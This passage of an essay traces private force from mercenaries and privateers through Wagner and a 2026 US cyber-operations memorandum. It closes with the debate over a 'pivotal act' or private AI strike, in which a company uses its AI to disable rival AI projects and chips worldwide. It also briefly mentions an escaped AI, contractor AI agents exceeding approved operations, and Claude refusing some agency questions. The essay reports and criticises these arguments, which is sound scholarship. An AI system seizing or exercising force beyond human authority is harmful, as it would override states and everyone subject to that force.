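In Fitzsimmons's account, the argument against mercenaries began with Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and writer, who thought them ineffective, cowardly and disloyal. Machiavelli claimed that when hired armies met at Zagonara in 1424, only three men died, and they fell from their horses and suffocated in the mud. In 1448 Milan's hired army defeated the Venetians and then joined them to attack Milan. Fitzsimmons's argument then needs a state that showed citizens fought better, and he chooses the Dutch Republic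 under Maurice of Nassau, who defeated a Spanish army at Nieuwpoort in 1600. Britain and Prussia had done well with mercenaries and ignored the lesson until they suffered defeats of their own. By the twentieth century people took it for granted that mercenaries were useless. Fitzsimmons quotes the military historian John Keegan, who repeated Machiavelli's verdict in 1987 without giving any modern examples.

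It is plausible that people first adopt a rule because it seems useful and later follow it from habit, and this fits Avant's account of Prussia well. But several of Fitzsimmons's examples are wrong or count against his argument. Maurice's army consisted largely of paid professionals, many of them English, Scottish, French and German, so it did not show that citizen soldiers were superior. Fitzsimmons dates Britain's change to its defeat in America, where George Washington surprised a Hessian garrison at Trenton in December 1776. Yet Britain kept hiring Hessians for the rest of that war and was still recruiting foreign troops for the Crimean War. Avant's date of the 1870s is much closer.

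The figures Fitzsimmons takes from Thomson also show that the foreign share of Britain's army fell from 54 percent in 1701 to 32 percent in 1778, before the defeat that supposedly caused the change. In France, whose victories taught Prussia to value citizen soldiers, the foreign share rose from 22 to 33 percent by the early nineteenth century. Fitzsimmons says this was because French leaders thought foreigners fought better, but the passage he cites from Avant is about Prussian captains.

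### Moral criticism of privateering

People condemned privateering on moral grounds for generations before 1856. Quaker meetings in Britain forbade their members to profit from it. Joseph Fox, a Quaker surgeon in Cornwall, owned shares in ships that his partners sent out against the French in 1778. After the war, his family sought out the French owners and paid them his share of the profits.

Benjamin Franklin had commissioned privateers as American envoy in France, but by 1785 he was comparing Britain's hundreds of licensed raiders to gangs of robbers and asking how a government that employed them could hang thieves at home. He had proposed that Britain and the United States give up privateering, even though he thought the Americans, who lived close to the rich West Indian trade routes, stood to gain more from it than any European country.

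Several governments tried to act on such views. Only Prussia agreed to the American treaty of 1785. In May 1792 the French Legislative Assembly called for negotiations to end privateering everywhere, but within a year France was at war with Britain and its minister Genêt was issuing privateering commissions in Charleston. In 1823 the American government proposed a treaty that would have abolished both privateering and naval capture of merchant ships, but the naval powers would not agree.

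Each earlier attempt to abolish privateering failed because some government needed privateers or the right to capture merchant ships. At the Paris congress in 1856, Lord Clarendon called privateering organized and legal piracy, unsuited to a civilized age. Franklin had said much the same seventy years earlier, but now Britain, the strongest naval power, wanted the ban for its own safety and could offer neutral states something in return.

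The diplomats justified the Declaration as a way to settle uncertainty about the law of the sea, which caused disputes between neutrals and countries at war. Its preamble does not call privateering wrong, either. If disgust at fighting for profit had been the main reason for abolishing privateering, governments should also have stopped paying prize money to naval crews, as Marcy pointed out at the time. Britain paid it until after the Second World War.

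Moral opinion probably mattered more in making the ban acceptable and keeping it in place. Clarendon could present a British advantage as a humane reform, and dozens of governments would have been much less willing to give up a practice that the public admired. Once nearly every maritime state had joined, a government that licensed privateers would have looked backward as well as dangerous. That may be part of why Spain claimed the right to license privateers in 1898 but never used it, although it also had practical reasons for restraint.

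### Ships and companies

The idea that citizens should fight their country's wars did not discredit privateers. Most American privateersmen were citizens attacking their own country's enemy, and their American defenders could appeal to citizenship, as Marcy did when he compared them to army volunteers. The United States, where citizen soldiers had the most prestige, held on to privateering longest.

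Avant's conditions do not fit the abolition of privateering either. Britain had just won a war in 1856, and its ministers overrode opposition at home without needing a divided elite. Her point about models does apply. Once most states had accepted the Declaration, later governments used it as their model, much as Cardwell's generation had used Prussia. The accessions of Spain and Mexico half a century later fit this pattern.

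People criticized the trading companies on moral grounds from early on. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that government by a company of merchants was perhaps the worst kind for any country. In 1788 Edmund Burke opened the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for oppression and corruption, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795. The East India Company kept its army for another sixty years, and in 1889 Britain chartered Rhodes's new company, which had its own police.

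Citizenship had even less to do with the companies. When the Crown took over the East India Company's army in 1858, it kept recruiting Indians, who had no vote and no say in where they fought. Avant notes that using foreign soldiers troubled the British less in India than in Europe. Fotherby argues that the law on mercenaries grew out of Europeans' division of peoples into civilized and uncivilized, and colonial armies show the same division in practice. France founded its Foreign Legion in 1831 and used it mostly in its colonies. Percy's objection about control fits the companies much better than the one about money. After the Jameson Raid, ministers left the South Africa Company free to make profits in Rhodesia but took command of its armed men.

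## What private military companies and new privateering proposals show

The four explanations overlap so much that it is hard to tell from the record before 1930 which is best. They differ on why the change came when it did, who gained from it, and why the use of private ships, soldiers and companies ended in different ways. They also imply different conditions under which governments would turn to private force again. The last column of the table follows from the causes each explanation proposes, though the scholars did not write it as a forecast.

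| Explanation | Why the nineteenth century? | Who gained? | Why did ships, soldiers and companies end differently? | When should private force return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted wars | Governments began to hold neutrals responsible for private acts | Governments that feared other people's quarrels | Each practice ended when it had caused enough trouble abroad | When a ruler can use it and believably deny it |
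| Great-power rivalry | Britain's trade had grown, and so had the American merchant fleet | Britain most of all, then neutral traders | Only privateers threatened the strongest power | When strong states want it, or weak ones need a cheap weapon |
| Trade, cost and naval change | Trade paid better than raiding, and warships became too expensive for merchants | Merchants, and states that could tax them | Each was a separate business with its own losses | When firms are cheaper than the state or have skills it lacks |
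| Norms and citizenship | Defeats discredited hired armies, and citizens were expected to serve | Reformers who wanted national armies | The duty to serve applied to soldiers, much less to ships and companies | Rarely, and under other names |

Governments have hired a great deal of private force since the 1990s, which provides an imperfect check on the last column. Unlike governments in 1850, modern governments already have large regular forces and an established rule against private war.

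### Contractors in Africa, Iraq and Afghanistan

A private military company sells armed or military services, usually under contract to a state. The industry grew as armies shrank after the Cold War. The United States cut its active-duty forces by about a third during the 1990s, which left many trained people looking for work and the military with fewer soldiers for support jobs.

Executive Outcomes, founded by a former South African officer in 1989, was one of the few firms that openly sold combat. Sierra Leone's government hired it in 1995, when rebels were close to the capital. With a few hundred men and some helicopters, it drove the rebels back and retook the main diamond fields. The government paid about $35 million, and a mining company with ties to the firm received diamond concessions. The firm left in early 1997 under a peace agreement, and soldiers overthrew the government that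 May. In 1998 South Africa banned giving military assistance abroad without government permission, and the firm closed at the end of the year.

The United States used contractors on a far larger scale. The Defense Department counted about 155,000 contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan in March 2011, compared with about 145,000 troops. In Iraq, contractors outnumbered troops by about 64,000 to 46,000. Most contractors in the two countries cooked, drove trucks, built bases or translated. Fewer than one in five were armed guards, and most of the guards in Afghanistan were Afghans.

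The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that private guards in Iraq cost about as much as a military unit doing the same job. Hiring guards saved money after the war, because the government could let their contract lapse but would have had to keep paying the unit. Congress had valued privateers in 1812 for much the same reason.

Contractors were harder to hold to account than soldiers. On September 16, 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American firm that protected diplomats, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqis. Iraq could not prosecute them because the American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi law. The Iraqi government demanded an end to that immunity, and a status-of-forces agreement with the United States ended it for military contractors from January 2009. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President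 Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

The guards worked for the State Department, so a government always made the decision to use armed men in Baghdad. The responsibility that should come with that decision was much weaker. But Iraq blamed the U.S. government and obtained a change in the rules, as the Mughal emperor and Frederick the Great had done when private Englishmen attacked their subjects.

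### The mercenary treaties

Governments have written two global treaty rules on mercenaries since the 1970s. In the first, Article 47 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they denied mercenaries the right to be treated as lawful combatants or prisoners of war. The article does not forbid anyone to hire them. A person is a mercenary only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict.
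- He takes a direct part in the fighting.
- He is there essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him far more than its own soldiers of similar rank earn.
- He is neither a citizen of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls.
- He does not belong to a party's armed forces.
- No outside state has sent him on official duty as one of its soldiers.

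Hardly anyone meets all six criteria. For example, some Peruvians guarded American compounds in Baghdad for $1,000 a month. They were foreigners there for the money, but they did not qualify as mercenaries because they earned less than an American private and their job was to guard a building. Their American supervisors earned far more but did not qualify either, because they were citizens of a party to the conflict.

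The second treaty, a United Nations convention of 1989, made it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and its parties promised not to do so themselves. It kept the tests of motive and pay but extended the definition to people recruited to overthrow a government. It came into force only in 2001, and fewer than forty states have joined, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The Declaration of Paris attracted more parties than that within a few years, when there were far fewer states.

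This contrast is good evidence for the rivalry explanation. In 1856 the strongest naval power wanted a ban and offered something valuable in return. In 1989 the demand for a ban came mainly from African and other newly independent states, which had suffered from mercenaries but had little to offer. Percy's point about motive explains the peculiar definition of a mercenary, but not why the great powers did not join.

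In 2015 the United Arab Emirates sent about 450 Latin Americans, mostly Colombians, to fight in Yemen. They served in the Emirates' own armed forces, so Article 47 did not apply to them. The Emirates, a rich country with few citizens, had recruited foreigners much as Prussia did in 1743.

### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross took a different approach in the Montreux Document of September 2008. The document restates the existing duties of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works, and the state where it is based, without trying to decide who is a mercenary. It also recommends good practices such as licensing, background checks and clear rules on the use of force. Seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, supported it at first, and about sixty do now, but Russia does not.

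The Montreux Document is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. A state that hires a company keeps its own duties under the laws of war and may not hand over tasks that those laws reserve for its officers, such as commanding a prison camp. The state is responsible for the company's acts in some cases, such as when it directs them, but not merely because it hired the company.

Switzerland went further at home with a 2013 law that banned companies based there from taking a direct part in fighting abroad and required them to report other security work in advance. The Swiss had banned contracts for foreign regiments in 1848 on a similar principle, but the 2013 ban affected little Swiss business.

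### Wagner

Wagner was a Russian military company that appeared in 2014, when its men fought in eastern Ukraine. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, ran and financed it, and Dmitry Utkin, a former Russian officer, commanded its men. Wagner later fought in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali, where it often received cash or mining rights. Mercenary service is a crime under Russian law. The Russian government denied any connection with the company for years, and Prigozhin sued journalists who linked him to it.

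In February 2018 a force that included Wagner fighters attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were working with local allies. The Americans called the Russian military, which denied that the men were Russian forces. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed the attacking force. Estimates of the Russian dead range from a handful to more than two hundred.

The denial suited both governments, since neither wanted a war between nuclear powers, but the men suffered because nobody claimed them in time to stop the attack. The case complicates Thomson's account, in which other governments gradually refused to accept such excuses. A government may accept a denial it does not believe if rejecting it would mean confronting a powerful state.

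Wagner became much larger after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That September, Prigozhin admitted that he had founded the company. In January 2023, American officials estimated that it had about 50,000 people in Ukraine, most of them convicts he had recruited in Russian prisons. By then he was quarreling in public with the defense ministry over ammunition. In June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, and he refused.

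On June 24 his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column toward Moscow. They shot down several aircraft on the way and killed at least ten airmen. The column stopped about 200 kilometers from the capital after the president of Belarus arranged a deal, and prosecutors dropped the charges. On June 27 President Putin said the state had fully funded Wagner and had paid its fighters about 86 billion rubles, or $1 billion, in a year. Prigozhin and Utkin died in a plane crash on August 23. The Kremlin denied responsibility, but many Western officials doubted the denial.

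The defense ministry then took over most of the company's work. Many fighters signed government contracts, and the ministry's new Africa Corps replaced Wagner in Libya and then in Mali, where Wagner announced its departure in June 2025. Wagner stayed longer in the Central African Republic.

Wagner resembles Wallenstein's army, another private force that became dangerous to the ruler who paid for it. European rulers took a century or more after Wallenstein's death to reduce their colonels' independence, but Russia reduced Wagner's within a few months because Wagner depended on the state for money, ammunition and transport, and a much larger regular army could replace it.

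### Is the state monopoly eroding?

The case that the state monopoly on force is eroding starts from Parrott's view that the wholly state-run army was an exception lasting about two centuries. Sean McFate, who worked for an American contractor in Africa, argues in *The Modern Mercenary* (2014) that the world is returning to a medieval pattern, in which anyone with money can hire force. Shipping companies, for example, put armed guards on their vessels around 2010, when Somali pirates were seizing dozens of ships. The pirates are not known to have captured a ship with guards aboard.

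The opposing view is that states still decide who may fight. To carry armed guards, shipping companies needed permission from the country whose flag the ship flew, and Britain did not allow guards on its ships until 2011. The guards could defend a ship but had no right to hunt pirates or take prizes. Executive Outcomes closed after a change in South African law. In 1997 Papua New Guinea's government hired another firm, Sandline, to fight rebels on the island of Bougainville. The country's army detained the contractors and forced the prime minister to step aside.

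Private people who planned a war without a state's permission fared even worse. In March 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer, and more than sixty other men who had stopped there to collect weapons. Prosecutors said they were on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. A South African court later fined Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, under the 1998 law for helping to finance a helicopter. The plot resembled the Jameson Raid, but this time the authorities also punished one of the financiers.

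The two views concern different questions, who supplies force and who may authorize it. Private firms supply more of the labor and weapons than they did in 1960, and that trend could continue without changing who may authorize force. The state monopoly on external violence is a rule about authority and responsibility. There is good evidence that states have kept authority, but their record on responsibility is much poorer, since Russia disowned Wagner for eight years and the American government pardoned the Blackwater guards.

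### Bills for new letters of marque

Some members of Congress want to license private force again. In 2025 Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee introduced bills that would let the President grant letters of marque against drug cartels, and Representative David Schweikert introduced one aimed at foreign groups that run online scams. The bills would allow private people who post a bond to seize the President's chosen targets and their property outside the United States. They are much shorter than the 1812 act and leave most of the rules to the President. They lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

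The bills would let private parties search for targets, as privateers did, but the targets would be criminals rather than a foreign nation's merchant ships. The holder of a letter of marque could choose whom to pursue within the category the President set, in a country whose government might not have agreed to the pursuit. Mexico would probably treat an armed American team on its territory as an attack, even if the team were licensed.

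### The White House memorandum

By 2026 the debate had turned to computer networks. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington research center CSIS, puts American losses to cybercrime at over $20 billion a year by some estimates and reports a fierce argument over "letters of marque" for hackers. Shortly after the administration published a cyber strategy in March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross denied that companies would run offensive campaigns, according to CyberScoop.

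On August 12 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), ordering a program in which American companies would spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy their systems for the government. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must coordinate on each operation, and a company may not act without their written approval and direction. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

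The controls have some familiar parts. The table compares them with those on an American privateer.

| | Privateer, 1812 | Company under the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress and a presidential commission | Presidential memorandum and a contract with a department |
| Who chooses the target? | The captain, among enemy ships | The company can propose one; officials approve each operation |
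| Security | Compulsory bond of $5,000 or $10,000 | Bond or escrow of at least $1 million, if the department requires it |
| Reports | Sworn journal | Regular reports, and immediate notice if an operation goes beyond its limits |
| Reward | Share of the prize | Not yet settled |
| Who judges the act? | Prize court, afterward | Officials beforehand; ordinary courts if someone sues or prosecutes |

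In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) see the program as closer to defense contracting than to "hack back", in which victims attack their attackers on their own authority. The program's text fits that reading because it requires operations to be "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government". In Thomson's terms, the company owns the means and the state decides on their use. But the text also lets companies make commercial agreements with businesses and use those businesses' information about attackers to propose operations. A bank might therefore pay a company partly to bring the bank's attackers to the government's attention, which would give private money some influence over the choice of targets.

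The company's liability is the least settled part. The company could lose its bond if it broke the contract. American law against computer intrusion has an exception for lawfully authorized work by law enforcement agencies, but Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has squarely decided whether it protects a private company working for one. They add that the Supreme Court recently refused contractors immunity, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, for conduct that the government had not specifically ordered or authorized. A company whose AI agents went beyond the approved operation could therefore be liable for the damage. The memorandum also leaves open state criminal law, lawsuits by third parties, insurance, and the law of the country where the targeted computers are. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) give the same warning in the title of their legal article, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed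 Cyber Operators*.

Responsibility between governments is clearer. If a company followed its written instructions and disabled a German hospital's server by mistake, Germany could hold the United States responsible, because American officials had directed the act. Germany would not need to show that the United States had failed to prevent a private wrong, as the Americans had to show against Britain over the *Alabama*. Once the written approval became public, the United States would find it hard to deny its role, though the memorandum allows for operations that are meant to stay undetected.

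Identifying the target correctly is a harder problem. The program covers only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, and it presumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This definition is looser than the ban on attacking state-associated groups that CSIS takes it to be. A Russian gang that works for an intelligence service only part of the time would apparently qualify as a target. The presumption also makes it harder for a foreign government that has disowned a gang of hackers to protest when Americans disable the gang's computers. The Americans in Syria had likewise used Russia's denial against it.

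*Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Nick Carr, who leads threat intelligence at Microsoft, about mistaken attribution and from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about escalation between states. In *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*, a former senior intelligence official told Volz that companies might be able to do things the government's own security agencies may not. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defense 16 days after the memorandum, although the timing does not show that the memorandum caused the revision.

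CSIS reports that companies fear lawsuits and retaliation against their staff, particularly from drug cartels, and it recommends a list of approved targets and a year of blanket legal protection from Congress. Bailey (2026) argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of companies large enough to matter are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks. If so, the program would mainly attract defense contractors and small specialist firms, as Cooper and Chertoff also expect.

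Officials had until October 11 to write the operating procedures. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling the program's leadership positions and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published procedures, named a participating company or announced an operation. The first status report is due in February 2027. One of its two recipients is the National Cyber Director. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the White House plans to reorganize the director's office under a new nominee.

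### Which explanations fit best

Cost best explains why private force came back. Governments hired guards they could dismiss after a war, shipowners bought protection that navies could not give every vessel, and the White House justifies its program by citing the private sector's scale, speed and skill. Cost also explains why the return has been uneven. Nobody has offered to build a private battle fleet, but many companies already have the people and tools to attack computer networks.

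The administration's restrictions make sense if officials fear that a private company could start a quarrel for which the United States would have to answer. Cost alone cannot explain them, because the cheapest way to fight foreign hackers would be to let every victim attack them. The administration instead required a contract, a written order for each operation and a limit on the harm, although these rules slow operations and reduce the number of companies willing to join. South Africa's 1998 law fits the same explanation. Wagner's history supports Thomson's claim that rulers value deniability and that licensed men pursue their own aims, though Russia took control of the group after a mutiny at home rather than a protest from abroad.

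Great-power rivalry is a good explanation for the weak mercenary treaties but a poor one for the memorandum. The United States, like Britain in 1856, has the most commerce to lose, so by Lemnitzer's logic it should be offering concessions in exchange for a general ban on private hacking. Instead, it has chosen to hire hackers. A similar bargain may be less attractive because a ban on hacking would be much harder to verify than a ban on privateers, who had to bring their prizes into port.

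The expectation that states rely on their own citizens to fight has held up worst. The United States used Peruvian and Afghan guards and the Emirates used Colombian soldiers, with little objection from their own citizens. The older objection Percy describes, to force outside legitimate control, has held up better. Governments that would not hire an independent army will hire a company under contract, and the companies try not to be called mercenaries.

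## Arguments about a private AI strike

The memorandum of August 2026 lets American companies attack foreign criminals' computers, but only after officials approve each operation in writing. Some people who worry about advanced AI have considered a much larger attack, a private AI strike, in which an AI company would use its own systems to forcibly disable AI projects or hardware in other countries without any state's authority. People who take the idea seriously think it might prevent a catastrophe, while critics object to it for several reasons.

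### The pivotal act

The idea grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist. He expects AI much more capable than humans to kill everyone unless its makers can reliably control its aims, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do that. He and his colleagues called an action that would end this danger a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is this strict because researchers might otherwise call any slightly useful project pivotal. It excludes curing cancer and raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent.

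Some of Arbital's examples involve no attack. A company might use its AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, giving them about 27 years of working time each day to figure out how to make AI safe. Another example is preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a time and with acceptable damage. A private AI strike would be a violent way to do this, though a state could do it too.

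Yudkowsky's best-known example, from a 2022 essay, is an AI that would "burn all GPUs", the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI systems. He said he was not advocating this. He thought every real pivotal act was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss, so he chose this one as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be. He also tested proposals for making AI safe by asking whether they could control a system able to destroy all the chips.

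### Why agreements might come too late

Chips are widely available and researchers publish their methods, so Yudkowsky estimated that five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He argued that if the first group builds a safe system and does nothing more, one of the others will eventually build an unsafe one. If all the leading groups hold back, they gain time only until weaker groups catch up. He concluded that the first group must use its AI to stop everyone else while it still has few or no equals.

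Yudkowsky saw no mild way of doing this, because a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop anyone. If the makers of a system that could destroy the world's chips had made a mistake, it could kill everyone, and they would not get a second try. He doubted that any company could control such a system, so he was describing what success would require more than recommending a plan. A company that used his argument to justify a strike would also have to be right about its own AI, and competition would give its leaders reasons to be overconfident.

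Yudkowsky's 2022 argument did not depend on who authorized the act, but by April 2026 he was arguing for force by states. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) proposes a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it with conventional weapons, even in North Korea. He defends the state monopoly on violence by arguing that, at least where a state works well, ordinary people can learn its rules and avoid its force.

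He also argues that unlawful violence would not work. If someone ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later, and AI development would continue. This argument is convincing about the attacks by individuals on companies that he has in mind, but it does not apply to a strike that disabled every project at once, which is what a pivotal act was supposed to achieve. His point about learning the rules still applies to such a strike, because a company that destroyed other people's computers on its own judgment would be using force that nobody could predict or avoid.

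### Critch's case against planning one

In 2022 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AI companies should forcibly shut down their rivals. He was relieved that the leading companies did not seem to agree. He accepted that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first company to build advanced AI therefore had to use force, because it would probably develop other surprising abilities before it was able to shut down its rivals. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate AI.

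Critch's main objection was that planning a strike could increase the danger in the years before it, even if nobody carried it out. A company that meant to attack its competitors would need employees willing to do it. Other organizations would distrust the company, and as it grew, its employees would begin to distrust each other. An executive would have to wonder whether someone with such views might leave with a copy of the AI system and use it against the company. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company built a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to act before rivals could defend themselves.

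Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for use against an escaped AI or a country developing AI recklessly. He objected only to AI companies planning to build these weapons themselves.

Later in 2022 he proposed that many states and companies reach the goal together, through what he called a pivotal process. Some might make the internet more secure, others might design the pulse devices, and others might install them in their own territory. Nobody would have to trust one company with the whole task, and the world would change in steps. He admitted that this would require solving very hard coordination problems and did not claim that people would succeed.

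### Replies to Critch

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People had proposed many rules for it and scientists had demonstrated frightening results, but governments had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to restrict, because its dangers are less obvious and its profits much larger. He also said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the chance that joint action would fail. He thought a company acting alone was more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude", and that this outweighed everything else. Critch replied that nobody could judge the act separately from the years of preparation it required.

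Wentworth's estimate implies a very low opinion of governments. If acting alone is at least a hundred times more likely to succeed than joint action, joint action has at most a 1 percent chance, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. If joint action had a 10 percent chance, acting alone could be at most ten times more likely to succeed, and Critch's concerns about fear and racing would matter much more. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development than he had predicted, though he still did not expect a ban.

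Yudkowsky doubted that Critch's alternative was any gentler. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He wrote that plans sound less frightening when nobody spells them out. Critch had offered the devices only as a simplified example, but the criticism is fair, because any process that could stop every dangerous project would have to coerce someone.

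Another critic argued that extra partners and procedures would slow down careful developers while careless ones continued. He pointed out that an option unlikely to cause harm may still leave harm likely. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the disease. One participant thought people disagreed because they had different expectations about how suddenly AI would change the world and how likely catastrophe was without drastic action.

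Under a compromise position, nobody would found a company to carry out a strike, but a well-meaning developer that found itself able to stop all dangerous projects should do so. This might avoid some of the hiring problems that Critch described. But if it became a general norm, every company would again have to fear an attack from its most advanced competitor.

Another weakness of the chip example is that governments could rebuild the factories. When a reader asked what the company would do next, Wentworth agreed that destroying the existing chips would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The company would therefore have to police the world's chip industry for as long as the danger lasted, and a single strike would become a permanent claim to a monopoly on force.

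### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over military contracts led several commentators to discuss what force a private AI company should control. The American company Anthropic had supplied its AI system, Claude, to the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its contracts did not include two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In late February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded access for all lawful purposes. It said no company could dictate its operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities, that current systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude.

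The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws on March 3, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged both decisions and has won one case and lost the other.

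| Court | Law | Whose conduct the law covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California, August 27 | Title 10, section 3252 | An "adversary" | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, September 25 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | "Any person" | For the government, two to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not reject the California judge's reading of the law in that case, but held that FASCSA was broader and required no hostile intent. The government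 had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the system might fail during an operation and cause deaths. It also found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

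Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed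 rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court or the department changes the order, contractors may have to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department.

### Force as a matter for states

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery in March, the technology analyst Ben Thompson defended the government's basic interest. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He concluded that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He did not want the company destroyed, and he agreed that AI-driven surveillance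 was alarming, but he wanted Congress to pass laws to deal with it.

Thompson distinguished this argument from one by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who said that voters can remove elected officials but not corporate executives. Luckey was arguing about who ought to control military power, and Thompson about what any state will tolerate, democratic or not.

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith agreed with Thompson. He pointed out that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, because a state that private people can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. He wrote that if one company had sole control of an AI far more capable than humans, its chief executive would in effect be emperor of the Earth. If several companies had such AIs, they would be warlords, with governments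 under them. He thought Anthropic could only overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, and he recommended submitting.

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, which Froman wrote just before the Pentagon's deadline expired, was more cautious. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, accepted that citizens had given the state "an effective monopoly on violence" and that only the democratic process should decide how to use it. But he noted that companies in a free market can usually choose the terms on which they sell.

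These commentators were writing about a supplier that refused two uses of its product. Refusing to supply force is different from using it, just as a Liverpool shipbuilder who turned down a Confederate order would not have become a privateer. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Noahpinion quotes at length, thought that private companies probably should not impose such limits on the military, but he argued that the government should have canceled the contract without threatening the company's other business. People who accept the state's monopoly on force can therefore still disagree about the case against Anthropic's contract terms. The case against a private AI strike is much stronger, because the company would be attacking people in other countries on its own authority.

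### Abuse by states

Froman also asked whether the people could remain sovereign if their government used powerful AI without limits. As an example, Anthropic noted that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, moving a dangerous power from a company to a state does little to make it safe.

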